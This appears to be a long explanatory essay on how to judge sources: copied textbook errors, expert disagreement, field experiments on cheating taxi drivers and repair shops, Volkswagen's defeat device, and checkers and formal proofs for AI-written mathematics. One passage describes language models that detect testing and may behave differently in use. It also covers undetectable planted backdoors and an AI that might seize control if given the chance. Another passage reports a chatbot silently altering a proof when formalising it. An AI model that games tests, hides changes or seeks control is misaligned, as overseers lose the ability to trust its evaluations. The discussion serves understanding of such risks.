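Partial copying weakens the evidence from a second textbook almost as much as full copying does. Suppose that authors who check a claim print it 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If one such author prints the claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 19. If two who checked independently print it, the odds are multiplied by 361. But if the second author copies from the first 80% of the time and checks only otherwise, the second book multiplies the odds by just 0.99 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2. It would take about 15 such books to add as much evidence as one independent author.

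Copied mistakes can last a long time. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) recounts how medical writers cited a nonexistent Dr O. Uplavici for 50 years. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech called "O Uplavici", which means "About Dysentery". A German journal printed a summary under that title without Hlava's name, later writers mistook the title for the author's name, and somebody added "Dr" to it.

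Authors can also make the same mistake because they share a misunderstanding. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) discusses six wrong claims that each appear in at least two standard textbooks. In *Failing Grade* (2019), Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada. Of those that defined or explained statistical significance, 89% did so incorrectly. A result is statistically significant when results at least as extreme would be unlikely if there were no real effect. This is easily confused with the result being unlikely to have arisen by chance.

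The 89% figure depends partly on how strictly one marks the definitions. Pegler (2019), in *Failing grade, or a C+?*, tentatively defends the "odds against chance" wording that Cassidy and colleagues count as a fallacy. Even so, a student who compared her textbook's definition of statistical significance with three others would probably find more wrong definitions and might take them as confirmation. Expert reviewers might not catch the errors either, because psychology professors often misunderstand the concept too.

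A reader can sometimes tell whether authors worked independently. Goldman says a second expert can add support by having evidence of his own, such as a separate experiment, or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons and finding none. Two chemistry books that cite separate measurements of the same quantity are therefore better evidence than five that print the same table.

### Choosing between experts

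When two books contradict each other, a general permission to believe what people say doesn't help, because the reader can't believe both. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

The layperson usually can't judge the arguments directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth answers as a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much. Even noticing whether an objection has been answered can take some expertise, because the layperson has to tell a real answer from one that only sounds like it.

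The number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence for it when some of them copied it from others. Goldman argues that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent, so he wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Credentials also depend on agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts believe.

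Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so bias need not explain the whole gap. But a reader who can't tell how much it explains has good reason to prefer the independent study.

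Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could check an expert's answers. He argues that a question can be too hard for laypeople at one time and easy at another. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repair worked. An expert who repeatedly finds one of the few right answers among thousands of wrong ones is unlikely to be guessing.

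Goldman argues that once a few experts have proved themselves, we can reasonably infer that the people they train are competent too. A textbook reader can reason in the other direction. If chemists who learned from a book go on to make dyes that hold their colour and medicines that work, the parts of the book they used are probably sound. This inference is weaker for chapters they never needed, and the reader has to allow for what the chemists learned elsewhere.

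Exam results are much weaker evidence than results at work, because examiners often take the right answers from the same books. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that students who misinterpret statistical significance "may be accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy" (Association for Psychological Science, *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of Statistical Significance*).

### Who corrects the mistakes

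Readers also have more reason to trust authors who are penalised for errors. Publishers of school materials in Texas sign affidavits that they have checked for errors, according to KSAT's *Texas Education Agency moves to correct 4,200 errors in Bible-infused curriculum* (2026). A member of the State Board of Education remembered fines of up to $200,000, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum* (2026).

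In February 2026 Texas's State Board of Education approved about 4,200 changes to Bluebonnet Learning, reading and maths materials that the state's education agency had developed and the board had approved in November 2024. CBS News' *State Board of Education says thousands of corrections needed to Bluebonnet Learning* reports that the problems included incorrect maths and wrong answer keys. Not every change corrected a false claim, and many replaced pictures that the agency had no licence to use. The agency put the number of changes at about 1,900 and pointed out that a missing comma needs correcting in every book that prints the lesson. An official called the factual errors "minimal" but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas' Bible-infused curriculum*.

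Four other publishers reported only 16 corrections between them. Bluebonnet has more components than their products, which explains some of the difference, but a book can also have few corrections because few people have looked for mistakes. If two books each start with 100 errors, and teachers correct 80 in one and five in the other, the book with more corrections is now the better one to buy. But the Texas list is still evidence that official approval misses many errors, since teachers found many of those listed after the materials had reached classrooms.

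Students can rarely see a list of the errors in earlier textbooks. *How does pharmacological and toxicological knowledge evolve?* compares the coverage of hydrogen cyanide in German textbooks from 1878 to 2020. The newer books mostly give current knowledge without mentioning what earlier ones got wrong. In some categories, including the lethal dose, no book from any period discussed outdated or incorrect content. A medical student who reads only the latest edition therefore does not learn how often the accepted answer has changed.

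### Measured error rates

The best-known attempt to measure the accuracy of reference works is a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica that the journal Nature published in December 2005. Its news staff sent experts 50 pairs of science entries without telling them which encyclopaedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The staff counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. The entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had 19 errors in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica, and accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between the two totals.

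Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. Britannica's editors complained that Nature had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted as omissions things the rest of the article covered. They said Nature had also combined passages from two articles, used material from a yearbook and a student encyclopaedia, and accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them. One reviewer, for instance, objected to the spelling "Crotone", which is correct. The editors added that a third more errors in Wikipedia was a large difference.

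Nature (2006) refused to retract. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but replied that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopaedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. It also said that it had used excerpts from both, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the points.

Nature's reply is a better defence of the comparison between the encyclopaedias than of the error totals. If 40% of the alleged errors in each were not errors, the true counts would be about 97 for Wikipedia and 74 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would still have about a third more. But hiding the source from reviewers doesn't correct for the use of excerpts, because cutting a long article creates more apparent omissions than cutting a short one. The study supports the modest conclusion that both encyclopaedias contained several flaws per science entry in 2005.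 It doesn't give the probability that a particular sentence is false, because entries vary in length and some of the flaws were omissions.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring individual claims in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They took a random sample of facts from English Wikipedia and used a language model to help people search for contradictions. They estimate that at least 3.3% of English Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in it. This isn't an error rate either, because one false date can contradict ten true ones, and the search would miss a mistake that every article repeats.

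Even an exact error rate for a whole book would average over claims that differ greatly in difficulty. A psychology textbook could be right about 97% of what it covers and still be among the 89% that explain statistical significance incorrectly. A student can reasonably rely on it for the year Pavlov was born, but should check its definition of statistical significance in a book by a statistician before analysing a drug trial.

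## Sources that respond to being tested

A chemistry textbook contains the same sentences for every reader, but a mechanic can give an expert one diagnosis and a beginner another. For this reason, some people object to treating mechanics and tax accountants as black boxes in the same sense as toasters. Unlike a toaster, a mechanic can notice that a customer knows nothing about cars, and may then sell her a repair she doesn't need, bill her for work he hasn't done, or leave a fault that will bring her back next month.

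The objection matters for testing as well as for buying. A source is responsive if its behaviour can depend on whether someone is testing it, or on who the tester is. A test record predicts how a source will behave in use only if the source behaves similarly in tests and in use, and a responsive source may not.

Suppose a motoring club sends inspectors to find out whether a garage is honest. An honest garage never invents repairs, while a dishonest one invents them for 30% of the people it takes for ordinary customers and for none of those it takes for inspectors. If the inspectors arrive in uniform, both kinds of garage pass every time, so even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. If the inspectors pose as customers and a dishonest garage never recognises them, ten passes multiply the odds that the garage is honest by 1 ÷ 0.7^10, or about 35. If it recognises nine inspectors in ten,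 ten passes multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.97^10, or about 1.4.

The guarantee weakens as inspectors and ordinary customers become easier to tell apart, as it did with the slices from two kitchens. If the club sends equal numbers of each, and the best possible guesser with the garage's information is right only 55% of the time, the garage's rates of invented repairs for the two groups can differ by at most ten percentage points, whatever its motives.

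### How sellers treat customers who know less

Economists call a service a credence good if the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Often the buyer can't judge the service even after receiving it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) review experiments in which researchers posed as customers for such services. The experiments resemble Pfungst's work with Clever Hans because the researchers changed one thing the seller could notice and kept the rest the same.

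*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of taxis in Athens. Five experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes, in groups of three who left the same taxi stand for the same destination at almost the same time. The first passenger only named the destination, in Greek. The second also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. GPS loggers recorded each route, so the researchers could measure detours and calculate the correct fare.

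Balafoutas (2013) explains in *Don't get taken for a ride* that drivers took passengers who were new to Athens, whether they spoke Greek or English, on detours about twice as long as the local passenger's. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers. Overcharging added about €3, or 25%, to the fare. Greece has a single national taxi tariff, so a Greek who is new to Athens probably knows the tariff but not the streets. The drivers who cheated seem to have mostly chosen the method their passenger was least able to notice.

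Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that drivers may also have been more willing to cheat foreigners because they were foreign. That could explain the inflated bills but not the detours, because drivers also took Greek-speaking strangers on longer routes. Either way, a local's experience is a poor guide for a tourist. An Athenian travel writer who took 100 of these taxis should expect about six inflated bills, while her foreign readers should expect about 23 in 100 rides.

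Sellers also respond to who is paying. In an experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Daniel Neururer tampered with a memory module in refurbished computers so that the computers would not start and displayed a clear error message. They took the computers to 61 Austrian repair shops, about a quarter of the country's total. Every customer asked for a bill, and at randomly chosen shops the customer added that it was for an insurance company. The average price was €70 without this remark and €129 with it.

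Technicians at the researchers' university then checked what the shops had done. Unnecessary repairs accounted for about a third of the increase, and only customers who had mentioned insurance received them. The other two thirds, about €40, came from overcharging for working time, as shops billed insured customers for about half an hour more. The shops might have spent that time looking for other faults, but the repair takes only 10 to 15 minutes and most shops bill by the half hour, so they could have done some extra checking without raising the price.

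Athens taxi drivers reacted similarly in a second experiment with 400 rides. They were about 17% more likely to overcharge passengers who said their employer would reimburse them than passengers who only asked for a receipt, although they did not take the reimbursed passengers on longer detours.

Henry Schneider's 2012 study of car repair gives weaker evidence of cheating. Schneider took a car with a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light to garages 91 times. On some visits he said he was moving away and had packing boxes visible in the back. On others he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic. The mechanics missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80% of visits and recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%. Schneider asked for estimates rather than finished repairs, so the best available proxy for overcharging is the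 diagnosis fee, which averaged $59.75 when he was leaving town and $37.70 when he might come back. The recommendations and repair estimates were much the same for both kinds of customer.

A garage earns nothing by missing a faulty tail-light, so many of the missed defects were probably honest mistakes. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) note in an early draft of the taxi study that Schneider acknowledged he couldn't rule out incompetence. They chose taxis partly because very few drivers take a long detour through lack of skill.

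### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A machine can also respond to being tested if somebody builds it to do so. Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while the car stays still, which is easy to distinguish from driving on a road. The laboratory results therefore guaranteed almost nothing about emissions in use.

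Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had hired them to test three diesel vehicles, and slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe how the team fitted the vehicles with portable measuring equipment and drove them on routes in California. They also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

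On the road, one of the two Volkswagens tested emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)).

This was black-box evidence, because the engineers found that the cars were much dirtier on the road without reading Volkswagen's software. They did need to measure the cars outside the standard test, since a thousand more cars would also have passed in the laboratory. But the road measurements couldn't establish why the cars were dirtier, because steep hills or a faulty part can also raise emissions. The explanation became public in September 2015, when the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. By then, the company had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to the EPA's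 account in Yacobucci (2015), a briefing for the US Congress.

### Tests too dangerous to run

Sometimes nobody can test a source in the situation that matters most. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new treasurer would steal if she had sole control of its bank accounts. It can watch what she does with petty cash, but it can't safely give her that control as a test, because if she stole, the money would be gone. It has to generalise from small temptations to a large one. If it could read her intentions directly, it would have much better evidence about the untested case, but it would still have to predict how she would act on them.

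Developers and outside evaluators of language models reported in 2025 and 2026 that some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a fault in it that no feasible amount of testing from outside will find.

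Researchers who worry that a powerful AI system might seize control if given the chance are in the same position as the treasurer's employer. If they relied on behavioural evidence alone, they would have to stage fake opportunities that the system couldn't tell from real ones. They can at least test safely how well the system tells fake opportunities from real ones, for instance by having one system make fakes and another try to spot them, as long as the two don't collude. But a system that misbehaved at only 1% of its opportunities would have a 37% chance of passing 100 fakes in a row, and retraining it on the fakes it failed might only teach it to recognise fakes. Seeing the system's aims directly would avoid much of this difficulty, but researchers can't yet read a model's aims reliably from its internals.

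### Checks that leave the box closed

Most customers can't read a mechanic's intentions either, so they need checks that don't depend on knowing them. Unannounced tests, like those in Athens, are the obvious choice because they give a responsive source no sign that it is being tested. But Athens had about 14,000 taxi drivers, and the researchers probably never rode with the same one twice, so their results describe the trade as a whole and reveal very little about any particular driver. To show with 95% confidence that one driver overcharges on fewer than 5% of rides, a tester would need 59 correct fares in a row from him, and he would surely recognize her by then.

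Monitoring a source in real use avoids the need to disguise a test. If a taxi driver behaves well whenever he thinks someone is watching, a passenger who follows the route on her phone benefits when he notices. Monitoring protects only against what it measures, though, so a map can reveal a detour but not a wrong tariff. Some motorists ask to see the parts a mechanic has replaced, but he could show them parts from another car.

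Even perfect monitoring of what a seller provides may not help much. In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published a laboratory experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers of a credence good. In one version, sellers could charge only for the quality they provided. Buyers and sellers achieved 16% of the possible gains from trade under this rule and 18% without it. The rule prevented overcharging, but sellers could still provide the wrong quality.

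Telling a seller about a first opinion can raise the price without improving the service. For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) took computers with destroyed memory modules to 103 repair shops in four German cities. At some shops the customer mentioned that another shop had already looked at the computer. Shops repaired 74% of these computers, compared with 76% of the others, and a successful repair cost €228 on average instead of €189. The average price was highest, at €242, when the customer passed on a wrong first opinion that the fault was irreparable. Bindra and colleagues suggest that sellers may expect customers seeking a second opinion to accept whatever they propose, or may take a wrong first opinion as a sign that the customer knows little.

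The experiment tested the effect of announcing a second opinion, not of having one. A customer who collects two quotes without mentioning either can still choose the cheaper one. She learns less about whether she needs the repair, because two garages that profit from selling brake pads may both recommend new ones. A mechanic who charges for the inspection and doesn't do repairs would give a more independent opinion.

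Customers can also use a seller's responsiveness to their advantage. In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer had callers ask car repair shops for quotes, and found that shops quoted higher prices to callers who said they expected to pay more. Balafoutas suggests learning a few technical terms before visiting a garage, or pretending to have a doctor in the family when seeing a physician. Such tricks may get one customer a better deal, but they don't make the seller more honest with other customers.

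### Incentives as a reason to trust

Liability gives the seller a reason to serve customers properly even when nobody is testing him. In the laboratory market, requiring sellers to provide at least the quality the buyer needed raised the share of possible gains achieved from 18% to 84%. The experimenters enforced the rule perfectly, which courts can't do. A patient may know that a treatment hasn't cured her headaches but be unable to prove it, and a car may break down three weeks after a repair for an unrelated reason. Liability also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating, such as a taxi driver taking an unnecessarily long route to the right address.

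Reputation can help where liability doesn't apply. When buyers in the laboratory market could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Recognising sellers made no further difference when liability or the rule against overcharging was already in place. Using data from Germany's automobile association, Rasch and Waibel found that garages within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway exit overcharged more often. These garages probably serve more drivers who will never return. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) finds that online ratings also help customers identify good sellers at reasonable prices, particularly on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews.

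But customers can reward only what they notice, and sometimes they reward the wrong thing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to an emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A firm that wants repeat business has a reason to pass cars that pollute too much, so its popularity with drivers is poor evidence that its inspections are accurate.

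An argument from incentives is a little like a design argument, because it predicts behaviour from what drives the source instead of from its record. In the simplest version, a seller who cares only about money will cheat if

gain from cheating > probability of a penalty × cost of the penalty

Athens taxi drivers can in principle lose their licence if a passenger reports fraud (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*). If losing it would cost a driver €30,000, an overcharge of €3 pays only when the chance of losing the licence over it is below one in 10,000. The chance may well be that low when the passenger is a tourist who doesn't know the tariff and is leaving soon, since such a passenger is unlikely to report anyone.

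If so, drivers who cared only about money would have overcharged nearly every foreigner. In fact, the drivers charged 77% of foreigners correctly, although they kept whatever they took and would probably never see the passenger again. In a later laboratory experiment with 128 people, fewer than a quarter behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings. Some sellers were generous, and others would give up money to leave a customer worse off. Incentives therefore seem to predict differences in cheating between groups of sellers better than they predict what a particular seller will do.

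Incentives work only on sources that can respond to them, and tests are often unreliable for those same sources. A garage that can recognise an inspector can also take a possible fine into account, but a toaster can't do either. A fine may still influence the toaster's manufacturer, as long as the fine depends on how the toaster performs in people's kitchens. Volkswagen needed good laboratory results to sell its diesel cars, so it had a reason to pass the laboratory tests regardless of how much the cars emitted on the road.

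## Checking the answer instead of the tool

Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm it, whether the stranger is a mathematician, a swindler or a broken computer. Finding factors can take far longer than multiplying them. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

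He reportedly spent three years of Sundays looking for these factors, but a patient reader could check them by hand in under an hour.

Multiplication acts here as a checker, a simple, trusted procedure that tests whether a particular output is right. Someone with a checker doesn't need to know a tool's record or how it works. Using a checker also avoids the main difficulty with responsive sources. She checks the same answer she is going to rely on, so it doesn't matter whether the source can recognise a test.

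Checking a tool's answers lets a user reject the wrong ones, but it can leave her without an answer. Suppose a program finds the right factors of a number one time in ten and otherwise guesses wrongly. A user who multiplies the factors and compares the result with the original number will never accept a wrong answer, though she will need ten attempts on average. This works well when there is time to try again. It works less well during a landing, when a flight-control computer that rejects its own output must still act.

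The user must also check every property she needs the answer to have. A program could always answer 1 × 8,051, and the product would be correct, so she has to check that both factors are greater than 1. If she needs prime factors, she also has to test whether each factor is prime.

### Answers that come with evidence

Many programs give answers that can't be checked by multiplying. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, checked such programs by asking them further questions. In one of their examples, a program decides whether two networks are the same. Given two railway maps without station names, it might report that they show different networks. The checker then tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, redraws it with the stations moved around, and asks the program whether the new drawing matches the first map.

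If the networks differ, a correct program always gives the expected answer. If they are the same, the new drawing contains no clue about which map it came from, so the program has a 50% chance of giving the expected answer in each round. A wrong report of "different" would pass 20 rounds about once in a million times.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, prefer to change the program itself. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with its answer, meaning a piece of evidence from which a checker can confirm that the answer is right. Suppose a manager wants to split her staff into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program would answer only yes or no, and she would have to take its word. A certifying program gives her one of two witnesses:

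- If the split is possible, it returns the two teams. She goes through the list of quarrels and confirms that each one is between people on different teams.
- If the split is impossible, it returns a loop with an odd number of quarrels. For example, Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. If Ann joins the red team, Ben must join the green team and Carla the red one, which puts Carla with Ann.

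Computer scientists call the two witnesses a two-colouring and an odd cycle. The program finds them by putting one person on the red team, everyone that person has quarrelled with on the green team, and so on. If two people who have quarrelled end up on the same team, it traces the chain of quarrels that put each of them there and uses the two chains to find an odd cycle.

The manager has to understand why an odd loop makes the split impossible, but only the programmer has to know that every impossible case contains one. McConnell and colleagues insist that the user should have a simple checker and also be able to see why the witness proves the answer. So the manager still needs an argument she can follow, but it can be much shorter than an explanation of the program.

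A witness can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a program reports that 23 is the largest number that divides both 299 and 391. The user can check by division that 23 divides both, but not that it is the largest. If the program also reports that 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23, the user can see that any number dividing both 299 and 391 must also divide 23, and so can't be larger than 23.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a bug turned up in LEDA, their library of algorithms. The faulty program tested whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and people had used it heavily for two years before anyone noticed the bug. A certifying program's checker can test every answer in daily use, including answers to questions the programmers never thought to try. In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn adds that a company could keep its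 program secret and publish only the checker.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to produce a weak kind of witness without becoming much slower, but their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which most users don't have. They consider finding a witness that people can easily understand to be still something of an art.

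### Testing a large multiplication at random

Some quick checks miss certain errors every time. Casting out nines, for example, checks a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by nine. For 83 × 97 = 8,051, the remainders of 83 and 97 are 2 and 7, their product is 14, and both 14 and 8,051 leave 5. But 8,501 also leaves 5, so repeating the check would not reveal that two digits of the answer had been swapped.

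In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way round this problem for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The bottom right entry of their product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a program gets this one entry wrong and returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

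Freivalds's test picks a vector r, here a pair of numbers that are each 0 or 1, by tossing a coin for each number. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is the correct product, the two results always agree. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
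| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

At least half the vectors expose the error in any wrong product, however large the matrices. To see why, let D be the difference between C and the true product, and suppose that D has a non-zero entry d in column j. Sort the vectors into pairs that differ only in their jth number. Within each pair, the two values that D × r takes in the row containing d differ by exactly d, so they can't both be zero. At least one vector in every pair therefore exposes the error. A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and k independent trials with probability at most

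(1/2)^k = 2^(−k)

A wrong product has about a one in a million chance of passing all 20 trials. Even if the program were wrong 99% of the time, the odds that a product that passed all 20 was correct would be over 10,000 to one.

The test saves no work on 2 × 2 matrices but a lot on large ones. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications of numbers, while each trial takes at most 3n². When n is 1,000, the full product takes a billion multiplications and 20 trials take 60 million, about a seventeenth as many. When n is 10,000, 20 trials take less than a hundredth as many as the full product. Faster ways of multiplying matrices narrow the gap.

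The 2^(−k) limit depends only on the checker's coin tosses, whereas the limit on a toaster's fire rate depends on what the household toasted. The 2^(−k) limit therefore holds for every pair of matrices, even if someone designed the program to deceive, provided the program has no access to the tosses in advance. If the checker always used (1, 0), it would accept C every time.

### Proofs from anyone

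A mathematical proof is also a kind of witness, because readers can check it without knowing how its author thought of it. But ordinary proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in, and experts sometimes make mistakes when they do. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a precise language with fixed rules of inference, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows the rules.

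Mathematicians who accept the kernel can therefore accept proofs from people and programs they have no reason to trust. One project on Reservoir, an index of packages for the proof language Lean, runs every contribution through the kernel so that even a hostile contributor can't add a false proof. It gathered 2,349 proofs in less than two weeks from eight people and an unknown number of AI agents. The same method helps with proofs too long for a person to check, such as the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Georges Gonthier formalised in the 2000s. Readers can understand the rules that the kernel applies to each configuration, even though they can't go through every configuration themselves.

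Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that few mathematicians wrote them. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. The big mathematical projects that followed needed teams of volunteers to fill in details, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A formal proof can be many times longer than the original, and one commenter on that post put the ratio at around 1,000 for some results about simple model computers.

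### AI-written mathematics in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce, although AI companies don't always supply them. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean, as Asher (2025) noted on a Lean discussion forum, so people had to judge its written proofs. The company tried ten research-level problems the following February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

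By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing formal proofs too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document of ten results, each with a proof that a computer can check. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas by other mathematicians without citing them properly, which a proof-checking kernel cannot detect.

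On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow of fluid can break down. The proof comes with a Lean version, which took 17 hours to write and check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. That estimate rests on a guess that research papers take 20 times as much effort per page as textbooks. The comparison is also between hours of human work and hours of elapsed time, during which an unstated amount of computing was done. The reduction in hours would still be very large if the guess were ten times too high.

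The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

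OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof.

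Results with a formal proof should therefore be treated differently from results without one. A model that solves only 372 of 4,000 problems can still be very useful if a kernel rejects its failures. Without a kernel, people have to find the failures by reading the proofs, and even careful readers miss some. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are correct, and reviewers accept all the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. They will accept 10 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones. If the same reviewers worked for a journal whose authors were usually right, a much smaller share of the proofs they accepted would be wrong.

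OpenAI has also announced a result that outsiders can't yet check, so they have only the company's word for it. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound enough to exist. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

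### What the kernel has checked

A kernel checks the formal proof it is given, which may differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A student who had written the faulty proof and saw only that Lean accepted the result might conclude that her argument was sound.

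Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper limits a function's derivatives, or rates of change, using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have produced two different proofs.

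The mismatch matters mainly to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma, because no kernel has checked the version in the paper. For someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can break down, the Lean proof is enough, provided its final statement is right.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate all mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. People can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as they did.

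Even a correct proof is of little use if the theorem is misstated. Goldbach's conjecture, which remained unproved for centuries, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", a program can disprove the formal statement in one line, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. The kernel would correctly accept this disproof, but it would teach us nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formally stated open problems, warns of such subtle inaccuracies, and the collection relies on people to review the statements.

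Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, though the statement may depend on many definitions that also need checking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared. At that point, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

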